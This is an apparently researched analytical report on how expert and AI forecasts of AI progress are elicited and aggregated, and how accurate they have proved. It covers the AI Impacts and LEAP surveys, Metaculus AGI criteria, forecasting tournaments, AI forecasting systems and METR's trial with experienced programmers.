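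Many researchers at the leading AI companies were never invited to take the survey. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented, since their employers publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers use new models months before the public does, and they often own shares in their employers. The heads of these companies expect much faster progress than most outside experts do. If the staff agree, leaving them out makes the survey's date later, but it is less clear that including them would make the date more accurate.

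### Every task in 2042, every job in 2098

AI Impacts also asked when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the combined answers, the probability of this reaches 50% in 2098.

This is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The chance that all occupations are automatable by a given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by then, and the 50% date for automating all occupations should be no later than the 50% date for HLMI.

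The question about occupations also asks about feasibility, so respondents were supposed to disregard how long companies and regulators take to let machines do whole jobs. That delay explains the gap only if they ignored the instruction. The gap can't come from asking different kinds of people, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar gap in the 2023 answers and points to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, so someone who thinks a war or a collapse in research is fairly likely should give a later date when that instruction is missing. The question about all occupations also comes after questions about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon. A researcher who has just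 thought about a surgeon's work, and tried to think of the last job a machine could take over, has concrete obstacles in mind. The phrase "every task" in the HLMI question is more abstract, and people may think mainly of the kinds of task AI already does.

Some respondents may also believe that a job is more than its separate tasks. A machine might draft contracts, research case law and interview clients better than a lawyer and still be unable to run a legal practice. But deciding what to do next and taking responsibility for the result are arguably tasks too, and the definition of HLMI covers them. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts considers the reason for the gap unclear.

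2042 can't be quoted alone as the date researchers expect. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. Most news reports still quote only the earlier date.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts has tested a smaller change in wording in every round. It randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions for the whole survey. Respondents give either the years in which they expect the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" version) or the chance of HLMI by certain dates (the "fixed-years" version).

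A consistent forecaster would give equivalent answers to both versions of the question. In the 2016 round, the median respondent to the first version said HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. Respondents to the fixed-years version, who were asked how likely HLMI was to arrive within 40 years, gave a median answer of only 30%. The same pattern appeared for most of the individual tasks and occupations in the survey. AI Impacts has continued to use both versions and combines the answers, so the published date is earlier than it would be if everyone had received the fixed-years version.

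*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two further choices an analyst must make to combine the responses. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst must choose how to fit a continuous curve to them. The analyst must then choose how to merge all the respondents' curves into one.

The choice of curve can shift the estimate by decades when a respondent's answers stop well short of 50%. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance within 40 years. Two standard curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, pass exactly through both points. The Weibull reaches 50% after 114 years and the lognormal after 151, though the researcher gave neither figure. This is especially a problem for distant results such as 2098, because the fixed-years version asks only about the next several decades.

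For the second choice, AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. That date shows little about how much researchers disagree. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance of HLMI by 2042 and the other half gave 10%, the published date would be 2042, although nobody gave a 50% chance.

### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost unchanged, so changes in the forecast dates between rounds are better evidence than the dates themselves. If a question's wording makes everyone give dates ten years too late, it does so in each round, and the error mostly cancels when an analyst compares rounds.

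| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059, and some later accounts still use that.)

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that interval. The date for all occupations came forward by 48 years over the same period, so researchers expected faster progress whichever way the question was worded. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six. It found that this made little difference to answers about human extinction, but it may still have affected the dates.

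Each round surveys a mostly new group of people, which can hide changes of mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that included both newly invited researchers and people who had answered in 2016. Among those who replied again, the combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Opinion appears stable if only the new researchers are compared with the 2016 survey. Their 50% date was 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for 2016, although the new question used the easier standard of almost all economically relevant tasks.

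Comparisons with older surveys are even less reliable. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013, whose median answer gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050. The latest AI Impacts survey produced a similar date, but this doesn't show that experts' expectations stayed the same, because the two surveys asked about different things. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. They also surveyed different groups, including attendees of AGI conferences.

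In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for HLMI has moved earlier in each of the three rounds since the first. If researchers can predict that next year's evidence will move their date earlier, they should move it now. Repeated changes in the same direction therefore suggest that a group reacts too slowly to evidence. The case is weak with only three changes, because even a group that reacted perfectly would move its date earlier three times in a row about one time in eight, and the first change was only one year. A forecaster who assumed that the trend from October 2023 to December 2024 had continued would put today's answer at around 2034, but two surveys are too little evidence that expert opinion changes at a steady rate.

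### Asking the same people repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. The panel answers new sets of questions and includes AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute published these results within weeks, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its own.

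In the eighth wave, the institute repeated a question it had asked in the first, in the summer of 2025. Panelists divided their probabilities among the levels of importance that AI might reach by 2040, on a scale Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

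Among people who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, but the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. Because the institute compared the same individuals, these changes can't come from a change in who replied. Some individual forecasts changed much more, in both directions. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

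The institute also asked about AGI, defined for this question as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Experts gave a median probability of 80% that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Their median year of 2050 is easy to misread because it is conditional on that happening.

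The experts' forecasts imply a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050, because they give a 50% chance only if a condition is met, and an 80% chance that it will be. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional chance rises from 50% by 2050 to 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows that ignoring the condition makes the 50% date several years too early.

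Two other answers from the same wave are hard to reconcile. When the survey began, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert gave 2030 as the date by which it had a 50% chance of reaching eight hours, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Experts may expect progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without checking one answer against the other, as people usually do in a long questionnaire.

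### A share of votes is not a probability

For LEAP's first wave, the institute wrote three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. It asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute at first reported this as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. It corrected the description after titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, objected that the question had not asked for a probability.

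Two imaginary panels of 100 people could give the same average answer, 23%, with different beliefs about how likely the rapid scenario is. On the first panel, everyone expects the evidence in 2030 to be mixed and is sure that exactly 23 colleagues will choose the rapid scenario, and nobody thinks there is any chance that it will be the most popular choice. On the second, everyone sees a 77% chance that nobody chooses rapid and a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that all 100 people do, so the average answer is also the probability of the scenario.

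The share can even be lower than the probability. Suppose panelists see a 55% chance that rapid will get 40 votes, ahead of 35 and 25 for the other scenarios, and a 45% chance that it will get only two. Their expected share for rapid is about 23%, although they give it a 55% chance of winning. An analyst who knows only the average can't convert it into a probability or tell whether the probability is higher or lower.

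The newer AGI question is better in this respect because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but the answers are still forecasts of opinion. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will need five years to admit it has arrived should answer 2045.

### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts. Two of its best-known questions ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will exist. In late July 2026, the community's forecasts were August 2028 and October 2032. The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters, roughly 1,800 and 1,900, so the four-year difference comes mainly from the criteria for what counts as each kind of system.

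To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person. It must also answer puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, beat three-quarters of students on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The last two conditions are harder to meet than they look. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which rules out almost any model whose developer trained it on a large part of the internet. Somebody also has to get the system to play the game under the right conditions and publish the result, so the forecast date of August 2028 depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to do this.

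For the general system, the Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges may use images and sound. The system must also do well on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems like those in job interviews, and be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from the instructions. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work in 2029, but thinks robots will be too clumsy to build the car until 2033, should answer 2033. Someone who expects AI to still be nearly useless in offices in 2033 could give the same answer.

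LEAP's AGI question doesn't require a robot, yet its experts gave a median year of 2050, about 18 years later than the Metaculus date. LEAP's criteria are harder in another way, because a system could pass the Metaculus tests without being able to do a single job. The forecasters also differ, and people who choose to answer questions about AI on Metaculus may be unusually impressed by AI. LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047 under LEAP's definition, so greater forecasting skill probably doesn't explain the earlier Metaculus date.

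Some researchers think AGI already exists, under a loose enough definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers that the website Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought such a system existed, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. With so few respondents, random error alone gives the first figure a range of about 14% to 30%, and the report doesn't explain how Cybernews chose the people it asked.

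### Experts in what?

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey know how to build AI systems or prove theorems about them, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this does not make them experts in forecasting AI. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, one reader doubted that such a broad group could all be experts. Another replied that the aim had been to survey machine-learning researchers, without implying that they had any special knowledge of AI's risks.

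Most respondents have not studied the long-term future of AI in any depth. In 2023 only about 10% reported that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. AI Impacts uses this figure to show that activists worried about AI did not dominate the survey. It also means that the great majority had no special reason to have worked out a date before they were asked for one, and the whole survey takes about 15 minutes.

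The answers suggest that technical knowledge doesn't settle the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 round, reports that researchers from Asia put HLMI 30 years away on average and those from North America put it 74 years away, although both groups go to the same conferences and read the same papers. This gap, together with the effects of wording, makes it hard to believe that researchers base their dates on evidence that outsiders can't see.

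AI researchers know which problems currently hold systems back and which methods have begun to work. This should help them forecast a year or two ahead. Forecasts for the 2040s also require judgments about chip supply, how long investors will pay for larger models, regulation and wars. An economist or a chip engineer may know more about some of these than an AI researcher does. This is a good reason to have a mixed panel like LEAP's, though we can tell which of its groups deserves more trust only after its questions resolve.

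Grace argues that policymakers have to bet on some view of the future, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't claim that the dates forecast in the survey are reliable. The survey also showed that people were wrong when they used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. The answers didn't have to be good forecasts to show this, since the claim was about what researchers think.

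## Forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasts for 2042 can't be checked yet, but several groups have made forecasts one to three years ahead, and the dates for many of these have passed. Most forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. They erred in both directions on AI's effects, greatly underestimating AI companies' revenue but expecting the public to be more worried than polls found.

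### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

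The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
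| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But a single advance in language models could bring about all four, so the four misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the lowest figure in the column.

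The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore be due as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge.

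Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, averaging 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Individual participants did not beat two rules that require no expertise, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend will continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, though, predicting no change would have been very inaccurate. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence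 that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term dangers to trust. But it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, so the scores so far don't help readers choose between forecasters who fear an AI catastrophe and those who don't. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

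### A survey about the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI developments over the following year. It found most of its 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, 12 years earlier than the date in the latest AI Impacts survey, so the respondents had unusually high expectations of AI.

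| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
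| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Where the table gives two starting scores, the higher one is from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result and the median made after it was around 10% too high, so the overall median happened to fall close to the result. The starting score of 24% also came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, measured 18.7% for the same model.

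Most of OSWorld's tasks were replaced or changed in July 2025, so its first and last scores come from partly different tests. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and leaves out two strong models that nobody had tested. The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was above the ceiling that OpenAI's audit later implied.

Respondents did worst on Cybench. Some didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, since these would suggest that their models could help criminals break into computers.

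AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act without human control, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to establish much, especially as respondents had to predict how OpenAI would judge its own models as well as what the models could do.

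People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. As in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy didn't help settle which longer-term view was right.

### An old starting figure

The revenue forecast was barely half the true figure, partly because the survey question supplied an outdated starting point. It put combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By December, annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, for a total of $6.4 billion.

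If a forecaster multiplies a starting figure by expected growth, an error in the starting figure changes the forecast by the same percentage. Starting from $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion makes the forecast 27% lower, whatever growth the forecaster expects.

The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the supplied figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion, closing $5.8 billion (40%) of the $14.4 billion gap between forecast and actual revenue. Epoch AI attributes less of the gap to the old figure. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple each year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, which closes 22% of the gap. On either calculation, most of the miss came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

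Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks and public concern, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it. On revenue, which respondents forecast least accurately, only 58% did, so they were too confident in those ranges.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey but predicted revenue of only $17 billion. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she first thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue for the year, then realized she had probably just multiplied the figure the survey gave her. She was somewhat too optimistic about most of the benchmarks, so her errors didn't fit the common belief that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate practical value.

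### Whether almost everyone underestimated AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with results up to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public expected much too little, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that those who expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

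His strongest example is FrontierMath, where he predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

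Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd also says AI reached this in April. But the longest 80% horizon METR had measured by 20 April was 1.5 hours. Todd may be using the date a model came out instead of the date METR measured it. The forecast was too low on either date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The published results conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, but Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

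GPT-5.2 was given 15 problems, so 33% means it solved five, and 53% would mean eight. Neither source explains the difference, but both figures can be right. The institute treats 33% as a minimum because the question counts the best score on any of the test's changing sets of problems. Most likely, another model or a later attempt solved three more.

Each problem is worth almost seven points, so luck matters a lot. Five correct answers out of 15 are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Luck also tends to inflate the highest of many noisy scores, and panelists may not have allowed for this. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that earlier models had solved only one problem each but three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total AI had solved. Still, AI reached this score within weeks, while experts had expected it to take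 until 2030.

Todd's most dramatic example is in mathematics. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Mathematicians have not finished checking the proof, which could take years, so scoring the survey's forecast as wrong is still provisional.

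These examples are not independent. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's tasks and the open problems all test mathematics or programming, where AI companies can train models on problems with answers a computer can check. If that training worked better than forecasters expected, their forecasts for all four would be wrong for the same reason. The revenue figures are more independent of the other four, although much of the revenue comes from people using the same models.

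The choice of questions matters as well. Todd grants that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. He thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. Progress has been about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Naam says the length of tasks AI can do in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than influential forecasts implied.

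Todd's claim is therefore right about mathematics, programming tests and revenue, but too broad for AI in general. He has a stake in the claim, because critics accused him of falling for company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he lists his own failures, and most of the forecasts he uses come from people who didn't share his view.

### Base rates and steep trends

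Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it a little for the case at hand. To forecast whether a government will fall this year, for example, they might start with the share of similar governments that fell in past years. The method keeps them from overreacting to news, and it works well because most things in politics change slowly.

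The same caution leads to large errors when something grows fast. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the midpoint between no change and a continued trend, and the trend then continues. For a quantity that grows 3% a year, she predicts 1.5% growth, and the result is only about 1.5% higher than her forecast. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, but she predicts 4.5-fold growth, and the result is 78% higher than her forecast.

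Todd made a similar compromise in early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

He also misjudged low scores. If a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 14% five years later, while extending the same rise in logits gives about 60%. On the logit scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is almost as large as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks trivial on an ordinary chart.

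A base rate can also be misleading when the event has never happened. No AI system had won gold at the Olympiad before 2025, and none had solved a Millennium Prize problem before 2026. The rate of past successes was zero in both cases, but it did not show how quickly the systems were approaching these achievements.

The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, may work well for forecasting AI, even though this style usually fails. It also reports a more skeptical view from some experts. They argue that because AI capabilities rise together, forecasters' errors from 2022 to 2026 may count as a single miss, and even good forecasters miss sometimes. If so, there is no reason to expect the next error to be in the same direction.

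The timing of LEAP counts against this view. Its panelists made their forecasts after the surprises of 2022 to mid-2025 and could have corrected for the earlier errors, but their forecasts for mathematics and programming were still too low. However, all the results so far come from one period of fast progress, so we can't tell from them how the same people would do in a slowdown. Raising every AI forecast to compensate for past errors would be a poor remedy, because it would have made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern less accurate.

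### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Most consist of a general language model plus software that makes it search for evidence, divide a question into parts and combine several estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The three forecasts are similar, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right.

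*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, estimates that a good version of the extra software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. It also reports that 86% of the winners in a fall 2025 tournament for AI forecasters combined several forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute did when it took the medians of human forecasts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and automatically generates others from databases of information such as economic statistics and share prices.

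Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions that AI systems face, and this estimate becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that most of those are short-range questions from databases.

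Another weakness of the questions from prediction markets is that forecasters are given the current market price. A system can do well by repeating that price, which already reflects the opinions of many traders. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested whether any forecaster on ForecastBench did better than the price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. Equal scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of equal judgment.

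Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which AI systems and its paid professional forecasters answer the same new questions. The professionals led the ten best systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), though this doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems was 12 points behind the professionals, so only the best systems have caught up.

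Forecasts of how AI would perform against human forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated it. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) cited projections that AI models could overtake its ordinary users' combined forecast by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In May, models without special software were still approaching the users' forecast. But Metaculus users gave only a 15% chance that an AI system would win the site's summer tournament, the Metaculus Cup, and AI systems took first, second and fifth place on 5 September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

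A cup has only about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches, although Preseen came third in one of them.

Profits are an even less reliable guide to accuracy. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but people are hearing about this because it was exceptional, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. An AI system can also make more money than a person without being more accurate on any one question, because it can search hundreds of markets every week for badly priced bets and a person can't.

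Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are skeptical of claims about imminent superintelligence, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on geopolitical events, because chance limits how well anyone can do. A tie between the top teams is consistent with their prediction, but it would also be expected if AI were about to pull ahead. Results from the next year or two should show which is the case.

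### Leaked answers and old knowledge

Developers don't want to wait months to find out whether a change to their forecasting system helped, so they often run a backtest, in which the system "forecasts" events that have already happened. A backtest is quick and provides thousands of questions, but the answers can easily leak to the system. The model's training data may include the outcome, or its search tool may find an article written or updated after the event.

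Even a modest leak of answers can make an ordinary forecaster look excellent. The public averaged a Brier score of 0.121 on ForecastBench (lower is better). A system that is only as accurate as the public but has access to the answers to a fifth of the questions would score 0.8 × 0.121, or about 0.097, almost the same as the superforecasters' 0.096. A claim that AI matches superforecasters is therefore much stronger when the system made its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, as on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus tournaments.

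A developer can reduce leaks by testing a model only on events from after its training data ended and by giving it saved copies of older web pages. But for a recent model, this leaves only a few months of events. Testing a five-year forecast this way would require a model whose training data ended five years ago, and models from that time were far weaker than today's. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of recent events from a modern system and then ask it to forecast them.

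A model's training cutoff causes a different problem in live forecasts. If the model doesn't find the latest news, it will start from an old figure, as did the survey respondents who multiplied OpenAI's revenue figure from August. Searching the web helps only if the model finds the new figure and uses it instead of the one it learned in training.

AI systems have also made the same errors as people in forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The systems learn from what people have written and often use the same base rates, so their agreement with superforecasters adds little independent evidence. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't help, because the system raises its estimates on every question about AI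 without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

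## Experiments and company records of AI at work

Most of the forecasts that have resolved were about test scores or revenue, and neither measures how much AI helps people do their work. To measure that, researchers have run experiments on programmers, counted the code they produce, and examined company records of which tasks AI agents finish. An agent uses tools such as a code editor to work through a task in many steps, without waiting for a person at each one. The measured benefits are mostly much smaller than test scores suggest. Some of the difference is real, and some comes from old data and inconsistent counting.

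Soon after METR published its first time horizons, Epoch AI asked why systems that could complete hour-long tasks about half the time had not taken over email, since most emails take less than an hour to write. One reason, besides low reliability, is missing context. Benchmark tasks normally come with everything needed to complete them, but a reply to an email about a job depends on whether the recipient wants the job and when she is free, information an AI system usually lacks. Horizons also vary by field. By one speculative calculation, chess programs of the early 1990s, which could only play chess, would have had horizons of hours or days.

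### A trial with experienced programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment, in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

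Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed first, access to AI could affect how long they took but couldn't affect how they were defined. When allowed to use AI, most programmers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

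The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, instead of the 46 they expected. The raw average time was 34% longer with AI, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues used the programmers' forecasts to correct for this.

The researchers also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers. The economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Both groups greatly overestimated AI's effect on real work in the same year that other forecasters underestimated its benchmark scores.

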